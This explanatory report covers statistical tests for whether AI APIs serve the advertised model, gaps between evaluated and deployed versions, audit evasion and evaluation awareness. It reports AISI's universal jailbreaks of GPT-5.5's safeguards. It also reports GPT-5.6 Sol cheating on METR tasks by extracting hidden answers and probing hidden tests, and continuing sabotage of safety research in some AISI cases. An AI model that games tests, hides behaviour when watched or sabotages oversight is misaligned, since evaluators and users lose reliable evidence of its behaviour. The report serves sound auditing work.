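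With a limited sample, the MMD will be a little above or below zero even for an honest service. To find out how large it could get by chance, the tester can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random, calculate the MMD again, and repeat this many times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantised some, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. They added a watermark to others, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also usually detected when a model had been trained a little further, even if the extra training was on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

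They then tested nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so anyone with the right hardware can run a genuine copy. Of 31 endpoints (each being one model offered by one company), 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. If all 31 had run Meta's weights, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged only one or two by chance, so most of these differences were probably real. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

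### Why a difference need not be fraud

A failed test means that the answers differ, which can happen for many reasons. A company may quantise a model to cut costs, add a watermark, or make a mistake in the software that picks the next word. Cai and colleagues add that a busy service may send requests to a less loaded version of the model. Customers may still have a fair complaint if the company kept quiet about any of this, but that differs from complaining that they paid for one model and received another.

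Some of the differences a test detects are trivial. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the Hamming test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted all the other characters by one position. When they put the space back, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

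A test can flag even a developer's own service. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested services that offered Qwen3.8-27B, another model with public weights. They had found earlier that the developer's endpoint applies a presence penalty, a setting that discourages the model from reusing words. When their definition of honest service left out such penalties, one version of their test flagged the developer's endpoint 27% of the time.

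Their remedy is to test against a range of honest services, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis. An endpoint passes if its answers fit the genuine model under any of 16 to 19 common configurations, which differ in penalties, system prompt, precision and temperature (how random the choice of words is). This reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to pass, because a cheaper model may look like the genuine one under unusual settings.

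### Ranking each answer

The MMD test works best with several answers to each prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition. Zhu and colleagues propose a rank-based uniformity test that sends each prompt only once. Its prompts come from real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so they should look like ordinary traffic. The tester has to run the claimed model locally, which requires its weights.

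For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. To score an answer, the tester uses the local copy to rank all possible next tokens at each position from most to least likely, then averages the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer with many unlikely tokens gets a high score. The tester then expresses the position of the service's score among the 100 local scores as a fraction *r* between 0 and 1.

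If the service is running the same model, *r* is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. One answer with *r* = 0.97 means little, but if half of the answers are above 0.9, something is different. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly *n* such fractions are spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest fraction, and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where it would fall if all of them were evenly spaced.

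With 100 queries to the service, the test flagged a Llama model on two commercial services as different from the local copy in at least 96% of trials. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model themselves on another type of chip, the test flagged it in 9% of trials, above the intended 5%.

They also varied the share of requests that went to an altered model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rates. For copies quantised to 4 bits, the average was between 39% and 64% across the three models, and the MMD test did a little worse on each. A hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules was much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%. But for copies quantised to 8 bits, which stay closer to the original, no test averaged more than 16%.

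### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider that wants to save money without getting caught could send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. Most of the tester's sample would then come from the advertised model, making the substitution much harder to detect.

Suppose that each answer gets a numerical score, and that the substitute's scores are higher than the genuine model's by half a standard deviation on average. The tester knows the genuine average, allows 5% false alarms, and wants to catch the substitution 90% of the time. If a share *s* of requests goes to the substitute, the average score of the whole sample shifts by only *s* × 0.5 standard deviations. The number of queries needed is:

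*n* = [(1.645 + 1.282) / (*s* × 0.5)]²

The first two numbers are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 90%. The tester needs about 35 queries if every request goes to the substitute, but about 3,430 if one in ten does, because the shift is then a tenth as large and the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the share.

A tester can do far better if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the genuine model would almost never give. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) call such answers "tells" in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* If half of the substitute's answers are tells and it handles one request in ten, each query has a 5% chance of producing a tell. The chance of seeing at least one in *n* queries is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which reaches 90% at 45 queries. Weapons inspectors use the same calculation when they sample a stockpile for false items.

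| Share of requests substituted | Queries needed, average score | Queries needed, tells |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 4 |
| 25% | about 550 | 18 |
| 10% | about 3,430 | 45 |
| 1% | about 343,000 | 460 |

Tells must, however, be extremely rare in the genuine model's answers. For the chance of a false alarm over 45 queries to stay below 5%, the genuine model can give such an answer at most about once in 900 queries, and the tester needs a large sample of genuine answers to confirm this. Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that with good tells, the number of queries needed grows only with the inverse of the share of answers that come from the substitute. They also prove that when the substitute is very similar to the genuine model, the number must grow at least with the inverse square of that share, whatever the test.

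### Asking for random digits

Their own method, IRIS, asks the service to produce random digits or coin tosses. Language models are bad at this in ways that vary by model, such as favouring particular digits or avoiding long runs. A classifier trained on labelled samples uses 179 features of each string to estimate how likely it is that the genuine model produced it. A string counts as a tell if this estimate is very low.

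IRIS needs only the text of the answers, so the tester can use it without having the model's weights. But the tester must collect the labelled samples from an endpoint known to serve the genuine model.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 models accessed through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. They paired each model with every other as its substitute, making 272 pairs, and mixed the answers so that 30% came from the substitute. With 80 queries, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. This average covers only the 218 pairs that were reasonably distinct in the samples. The other 54 included many pairs of closely related models, such as two from the same family, and the authors class these as known hard cases.

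The method can also estimate what share of requests a substitute model answered. Suppose 2% of the genuine model's strings are tells, 62% of the substitute's are, and 20% of the strings in the service's answers are. The estimated share is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02), or 30%. In the experiments, estimates were typically within four percentage points of the true share. Without samples from the substitute, the tester can estimate only a minimum share, but the detection rate drops only slightly, to 78%.

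Several things can defeat IRIS besides a closely related model. If the service runs the model at a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, so repeating a question produces nothing new. A provider might also learn to recognise requests for random digits and send those to the genuine model. IRIS is designed to ignore changes in temperature or reasoning effort, on the grounds that a provider that charges by the token gains nothing from them. That makes sense for catching resellers who cheat, but an evaluator of the whole deployed system would also want to know about a change like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

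IRIS can raise an alarm even when the model is the same. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of companies that offered the same open model, and IRIS could tell the companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed this to quantisation and differences in low-level software.

### Counting the answers that don't fit

API-TAIL, by Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, also targets partial substitution but uses ordinary prompts. It relies on the observation that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers slightly, while partial substitution adds a few very unusual answers. The tester needs the claimed model's weights, but only needs text from the service.

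The tester runs each answer through the local copy and adds up how surprising its tokens are. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The answer's score is:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ is the model's average surprisal there, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. A typical answer from the model scores near zero. The tester then finds the single temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero overall, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the honest configurations would normally produce.

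Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints they had reason to think were serving the advertised model, with 200 requests per audit. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. To measure detection, they replaced 10% of a batch of genuine answers with answers from another model. Across 16 combinations of models and test conditions, the median detection rate was 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one processor.

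The test was least reliable when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. When that release came from an outside provider, the test caught it 69% of the time in the longer of the two answer formats, and 93% of the time with 400 requests. When it came from the developer's own platform, detection in that format never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. A developer's older model is a natural substitute for its newer one, and OpenAI has rerouted some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2.

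API-TAIL also flags some openly documented practices. One provider states that it adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged that provider's endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### How the four tests compare

The table lists the main results. The detection rates come from different models and kinds of substitution, so they can't be used to rank the tests.

| Test | What the tester needs | Queries to the service | Detection | False alarms | Weak against |
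|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues | Answers from a genuine copy | 250 | Median 77% for altered copies | 5% by design | Slight changes in precision |
| Rank-based uniformity test, Zhu and colleagues | The genuine weights | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit copies, averaged over all shares | 6–9% for a genuine copy on another chip | 8-bit copies |
| IRIS, Zhang, Zhang and Qin | A trusted endpoint | 80 | 85% at a 30% share, for distinct pairs | 1.7% | Close relatives, zero temperature |
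| API-TAIL, Mei and colleagues | The genuine weights | 200 | Median 99% at a 10% share | 6.9% at most | The previous release |

Each team also ran some of the earlier tests, and each found that its own did best. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test beat the MMD test in most of their trials. Zhang, Zhang and Qin then found that the rank-based test was only a little better than guessing when 20% of answers came from a substitute model. Mei and colleagues report that neither of the two older tests ever caught a 10% substitution with 200 requests, but they had recalibrated both to tolerate their whole range of honest settings, which neither was designed to do. An independent comparison on the same services would be more convincing.

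### Subtle substitution

Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tests based only on a model's text are unreliable against subtle substitution. They trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from the output of quantised copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier work had reported that the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models of one family. The MMD test also did badly on the smaller models they quantised, detecting the change less than 20% of the time.

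The newer tests are better at catching a different model, including one that answers only some requests, but they still often miss subtle changes such as 8-bit copies and previous releases. How much that matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. An 8-bit copy that no statistical test can distinguish from the original will probably perform about as well on most tasks, so a customer loses little. But a small change in a model's average behaviour could hide a large change in rare cases, which are often what safety evaluators care about most. A model that behaves normally except when a prompt contains a particular phrase would pass every test described here unless one of the test prompts contained that phrase.

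A provider can also try to evade detection. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test questions, such as those from well-known benchmarks, and sends only those to the genuine model. The rank-based test is designed to prevent this by using real users' prompts, but Zhu and colleagues say they haven't checked whether a provider could still spot their audits. A provider could also train the cheaper model to imitate the genuine one's fingerprint, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a 2026 experiment in which this worked.

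Some services return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Cai and colleagues found that these give testers much stronger evidence than text alone. But in March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none, and OpenAI returned them only for the 20 most likely tokens. Providers can also fake the numbers or stop supplying them. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest using secure hardware, which they consider more dependable, though providers would have to adopt it.

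### The shadow API audit

Substitution seems to happen in at least one part of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in some countries, including China, and their prices are high for many researchers. Unofficial resellers offer these users what they say are the same models through the resellers' own accounts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They found 17 of them by searching the code that accompanied research papers, and identified 187 papers that used them. Individuals who don't disclose their identity run 15 of the 17.

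The team audited 24 endpoints in depth, eight models on each of three of the services. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

The team checked its tools on six endpoints of its own, where it knew which model was answering. LLMmap wrongly flagged a genuine model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. The MMD test wrongly flagged 5% and missed 19%. LLMmap's rates give a failed check a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.03, or about 32, which would raise a 50% suspicion of substitution to 97%. At the same rates, LLMmap would produce fewer than one false alarm, on average, among 24 honest endpoints. It may be less accurate in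 practice, because the check used only three kinds of substitution, all modelled on what the team had already found.

Testers can more easily show that a model isn't the advertised one than identify which model it is. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3% on the same test, so GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have answered all the questions. The fingerprint match may have been wrong, or the services may have used the substitute for only some requests.

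Four of the 11 failures don't look like simple cost-cutting, because the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a mismatch contradicts the seller's claim but doesn't show what the seller intended. They also don't extend their results to the other 14 services.

A tester who checks only a model's identity can approve a service that performs much worse than the official one. Three resellers offered Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and all three matched its fingerprint. But on questions from a medical licensing exam, they got about 37% right, while the official service got 84%. The team suspects that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, which would save money and leave the fingerprint intact. If so, the resellers used the advertised weights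 but deployed a much weaker system than the one Google sells.

### Where the reference comes from

All of these tests compare a service with a reference that the tester already believes is genuine. For an open model, a reference is fairly easy to get because the developer has published the weights. Many people hold copies, and a company that later serves a different model can't change those copies. Gao and colleagues could test nine companies against Meta's weights without asking any of them for help.

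Developers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude keep the weights private, so outsiders can't use the rank-based test or API-TAIL, which both need them. MMD tests, fingerprints and IRIS don't need the weights, because a tester can use the developer's official service as the reference. The shadow API audit used this method, which is a reasonable way to check a reseller, since OpenAI and Google have no obvious reason to help resellers pass.

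Comparing a service with a reference model doesn't work when the tester is examining the developer itself. If the question is whether OpenAI's own service runs the model OpenAI says it does, comparing the service with itself proves nothing. Any other reference would also have to come from OpenAI, whether as a copy of the weights, a set of saved answers or a private endpoint. A developer that served the wrong model to the public could supply the same wrong model as the reference. Inspectors who compare warheads with a reference warhead face the same problem.

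Better statistics can't fix this. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many existing methods assume access that hosted services don't give, and proposes using the reasoning summaries that some services display. These summaries may give testers more information than the final answer, but testers would still need to know what the genuine model's summaries look like.

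A reference from the developer is still useful because it commits the developer to something specific. If an evaluator receives weights or a large set of answers before a model's release, the public service has to keep matching them, so a developer that wanted to cheat would have to do so consistently. Gao and colleagues' test can also compare two samples taken from the same service on different dates, which requires no reference from the developer. An evaluator could save a few hundred answers on the day of an assessment and repeat the prompts every week through an ordinary paid account. A sudden difference would be a good reason to ask the developer what had changed, although routine updates would cause many of these differences.

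Such monitoring can show only that the service still behaves as it did on the first day. The evaluator would need other evidence that the service was running the declared model that day, and that the developer hadn't prepared a special version for the assessment.

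## Does the version that evaluators test match the version in use?

The version that evaluators test often differs slightly from the version in use, and developers usually admit this. Outside evaluators do much of their work in the weeks before a release, while the developer is still changing the model and the software around it, so they may test an earlier version of the weights, or the final weights with different safeguards. A developer may also submit a version tuned to do well on the test, and some systems behave differently when they detect a test.

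### Earlier checkpoints

Between 2 and 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested two checkpoints of the model, which are copies of its weights saved during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, says that these "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said that outside evaluators of its earlier o3 model had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also received an early version of the safeguards.

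Small changes in the weights can matter. After AISI published its first tests of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, it received a newer checkpoint. AISI reports that the newer checkpoint did better in cybersecurity and was the first to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Further training usually makes a model more capable, so tests of an early checkpoint tend to understate what the released model can do. Changes in refusals are harder to predict, because a developer may spend the last weeks before release making the model refuse more harmful requests or fewer harmless ones.

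AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested what OpenAI calls a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't easily confirm that description, because statistical identity tests are weakest at distinguishing closely related models. A better check is to rerun the evaluators' tests after release, as SecureBio planned, although by then the public already has the model.

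### Safeguards that changed after the test

The safeguards caused a more serious mismatch in the same release. GPT-5.5 was better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's earlier models, so the company relied on trained refusals, filters and monitoring to keep most users from misusing it. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that gets past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools.

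OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI's own evidence is that the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside testers all failed against the launch configuration. This shows that the safeguards stopped attacks OpenAI already knew about, but not how long an expert would need to find a new one, which AISI had measured at six hours before the updates.

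Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is a slight overstatement because some testers came from outside the company, but OpenAI organised their work and reported the results itself.

Tests of the next release make the doubts about GPT-5.5 more reasonable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. AISI had help that real attackers wouldn't have, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the filters. But OpenAI considered these safeguards its most robust yet, so GPT-5.5's final safeguards might well have failed against a skilled team too.

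For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also gave four private testing organisations a special endpoint meant to mirror the product's behaviour. This should reduce the mismatch, but the testers still depended on OpenAI to make the copy accurate.

### When to switch the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to test a version other than the one in use. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have planned one. OpenAI switched off the content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model itself often refused, which limited what SecureBio could conclude from one set of biology tasks. CAISI ran its cyber tests mainly on launch versions and used a version with reduced refusals when the launch versions refused. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that cybersecurity and biosafety testers had GPT-5 models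 both with and without safeguards.

The right version to test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds of claim, and the table adapts its advice.

| Claim | What to test | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | The model with few or no refusals, good tools and a large budget | Whether ordinary users can get at that ability |
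| The safeguards prevent misuse | The exact safeguards in service, against a skilled attacker | What the model could do without them |
| One model is better than another | Both models with the same tasks, tools and budget | How well each would do with tools built for it |

Testing a model without its safeguards gives a result closer to the upper limit of what the model can do, but rarely reaches that limit. When AISI raised the token budget in its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

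Evaluators can learn little about the safety of the released product from a test with its safeguards switched off. In preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used an automated search to find a universal jailbreak, then tried it on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. With OpenAI's initial safeguards switched on, the success rate under the jailbreak fell to 10.0%, and after further changes it fell to zero. That final result applies to the public service, but only for that one attack, and AISI continued to find others.

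### Three estimates for one model

An evaluator with the right version may still not get a usable result. In June 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI agents on long software tasks, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to both the final checkpoint and what it calls a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

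This was hard to estimate because Sol often cheated, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
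|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much work the model can do as instructed. But a model that cheats on a task may have been able to do it properly, so the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low.

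METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores are controlled artefacts, so part of this outside judgement rests on the developer's own evidence. Cheating had also distorted an earlier result, though much less. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating.

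### A version tuned for a ranking

LMArena runs a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417, which put the model second. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. It had published the weights of a different version, which came about 32nd when LMArena ranked it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters.

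Meta had disclosed the difference, so this wasn't outright concealment, but many readers would have assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. Outsiders noticed the mismatch within days because they had the published weights.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), argued that the problem went well beyond one model. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best result. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 27 equally good variants each have a random error of 10 points, the top one will score about 20 points too high on average.

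LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and methods, and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which variant people prefer. New votes after release gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of tuning. A developer that tries 27 variants learns what voters like, and further votes may only confirm that the winner appeals to them.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a proven case of a product that behaved differently when tested. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, software in the cars detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road,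 where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University, funded by the International Council on Clean Transportation, had exposed the difference by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and measuring their emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so normal driving couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

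The road tests didn't show why the cars behaved differently on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but Californian regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. The company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests only in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

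The road tests worked because they measured the same pollutant against the same limit, with instruments Volkswagen didn't control, in conditions its software didn't detect as a test. An AI evaluator who uses an ordinary paid account and realistic requests is trying to do the same.

### What an auditor must know in advance

A provider that can see an auditor's questions can change its responses to those questions alone, whereas Volkswagen's software reacted to any laboratory test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators searched for scam adverts. Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that came up. The regulators' results then appeared free of scams, although Meta hadn't paid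 for systematic checks on its advertisers.

A provider may need to change very few answers. Suppose that a lender uses a model to approve or reject loans, and that the rules allow the approval rates for men and women to differ by at most 10 percentage points. The auditor submits 200 applications from each group. The model approves 120 men and 98 women, or 60% and 49%, so the lender should fail. If it reports two of the rejected women as approved, the gap falls to 10 points and it passes. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of changes is at least:

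*m* = (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

Here that is 0.01 × 200, or two.

The auditor can defend against this by knowing some of the answers beforehand. Godinot and colleagues call these questions canaries. An auditor might have collected the answers earlier through the provider's public service, or paid people to work them out. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* canaries, the chance of catching it is:

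P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

Here *q* is the probability that the provider can't tell a canary from any other question. If the provider can never tell, *q* is 1, and the formula is the one weapons inspectors use for random samples. With 20 such canaries among 400 questions, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a provider that changes two answers and an 88% chance of catching one that changes 40. If the provider recognises half of the canaries, the chance of catching 40 changes drops to 64%.

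The auditor also has to keep this knowledge secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has some idea of which sets of answers an honest provider might give. It proves that a provider that knows this too can always appear both fair and honest, by submitting one of the plausible sets that is fair. At least one must be, because otherwise the auditor would know without an audit that the provider was unfair. A test based on a public dataset therefore gives no guarantee against a provider willing to cheat.

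Testing a provider on private examples gives an auditor only partial protection. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor collect such examples with known answers and reject any provider that disagrees with too many of them. If the auditor sets the limit too low, honest providers will fail because of ordinary mistakes, but setting it too high gives a dishonest provider more room to hide unfairness.

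*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses and that the provider can't change an answer once given. Each answer then rules out some of the models that the provider could be running, and the auditor can choose the next question to narrow them down further. But if that type of model can fit any set of answers, earlier answers don't limit later ones, so choosing questions carefully works no better than choosing them at random. Large neural networks come close to being this flexible.

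Godinot and colleagues instead propose hiding from the provider which questions the auditor will use. The provider answers a much larger set, say 4,000 questions instead of 400, and commits to its answers. The auditor then collects only the 400 it needs, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without the owner learning which ones. The provider can no longer make just enough changes to pass, because too few of them might be among the 400. By a rough calculation, the lender would have to change about 175 of the 4,000 answers to be 95% sure of passing. Twenty canaries would then catch it about 60% of the time, instead of 10%.

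The provider has to take part in this procedure, so a regulator would need the power to impose it. The guarantees are also worked out for models that give a fixed yes or no to each question. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a mismatch on one canary would be weak evidence that the deployed model differs from the tested one.

### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to recognise a test. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Evaluators worry that a model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in use, or hide what it can do. A test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it is in use. If the model detects signs that its environment is artificial, it may be more careless than it would be with real users.

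Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript above a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human participants and 50% for guessing. But a model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted.

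More recent measurements count how often models mention in their written reasoning that they might be being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found clear signs of this in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that Apollo had found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The two figures for GPT-5.5 are so far apart that the rate probably depends heavily on which tests or checkpoint Apollo used, and the two sets of figures can't reliably be combined into a trend. The fall from 43% to 16% may mean that Sol notices tests less often, or only that it writes about them less.

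Models can be most likely to suspect a test when their suspicion would most distort the results. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But it showed signs of suspecting a test in 52% of these samples, compared with none when Apollo removed the incentive. A model that suspects a test may also misunderstand its purpose. In one of Apollo's tests of Sol, the model was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples.

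Evaluators can estimate how much misbehavior a model's awareness of being tested might hide. AISI placed Sol in the middle of tasks where an AI agent had already started to sabotage safety research. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases and showed awareness of the evaluation in 9%. If Sol would have continued the sabotage in all of that 9% without noticing the test, the true rate would be about 10%. That estimate is probably far too pessimistic, but it leaves out any cases where Sol noticed the test and didn't put it in writing.

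Replaying real conversations is the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's road test. OpenAI takes past conversations between users and an older model, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts the bad ones. Sol almost never reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in these replays, but did so much more often in some purpose-built tests. OpenAI also checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite the last replies in its own past conversations with users. The estimated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

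Replays are harder for coding agents, which change files and use other systems as they work. OpenAI simulates the responses the agent would get from its tools. In a check for GPT-5.5, a model asked to pick the real session over the simulated one was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

These replays test the model without the filters used in the deployed product, so they don't fully show how the product behaves. They also require users' conversations, which the developer holds. An outside evaluator without access to those conversations can't repeat the replays and has to rely on the developer's figures.

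## How much does deeper access improve an outside assessment?

A developer could remove some of these blind spots by showing evaluators more, such as users' conversations, training records or the model's internal computations. In 2024, when most outside evaluators could only send prompts and read answers, Casper and colleagues argued that such access was too limited for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every prompt, so an audit that relies on prompts alone can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). Apollo Research, which took part in that work, argues that looking inside a model gives greater confidence in claims about its safety.

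Access has since improved, though unevenly. Some evaluators can now read a model's raw chain of thought, the private reasoning it writes before it answers. But Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

### Three levels of access

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't specify what that means in practice, so in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels.

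| Level | Access to the model | Information | Errors it can remove | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, sometimes with filters off and raw reasoning visible | System prompt, tools, list of safeguards, yes-or-no statements about internal tests | Missing obvious flaws; mistaking a refusal for inability | Staff time |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including token probabilities and further training on the evaluator's own data | Run settings, methods of internal tests, accuracy of the filters | Noisy estimates; missing abilities that a little training brings out | Evaluators could work out the model's size and design, or leak ways around the filters |
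| AL3 | White-box, including all internal computations and the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data, design of the surrounding software | Missing behaviour that no test prompt happens to trigger; trusting misleading internal results | The greatest risk that someone copies the model or defeats its safeguards |

The gain from AL1 to AL2 can be large. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only text needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator who can read the probability of every possible next token can calculate the 1-in-1,000 figure in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. This works only for answers the evaluator thought to write out, and the model could express the same content in many other ways.

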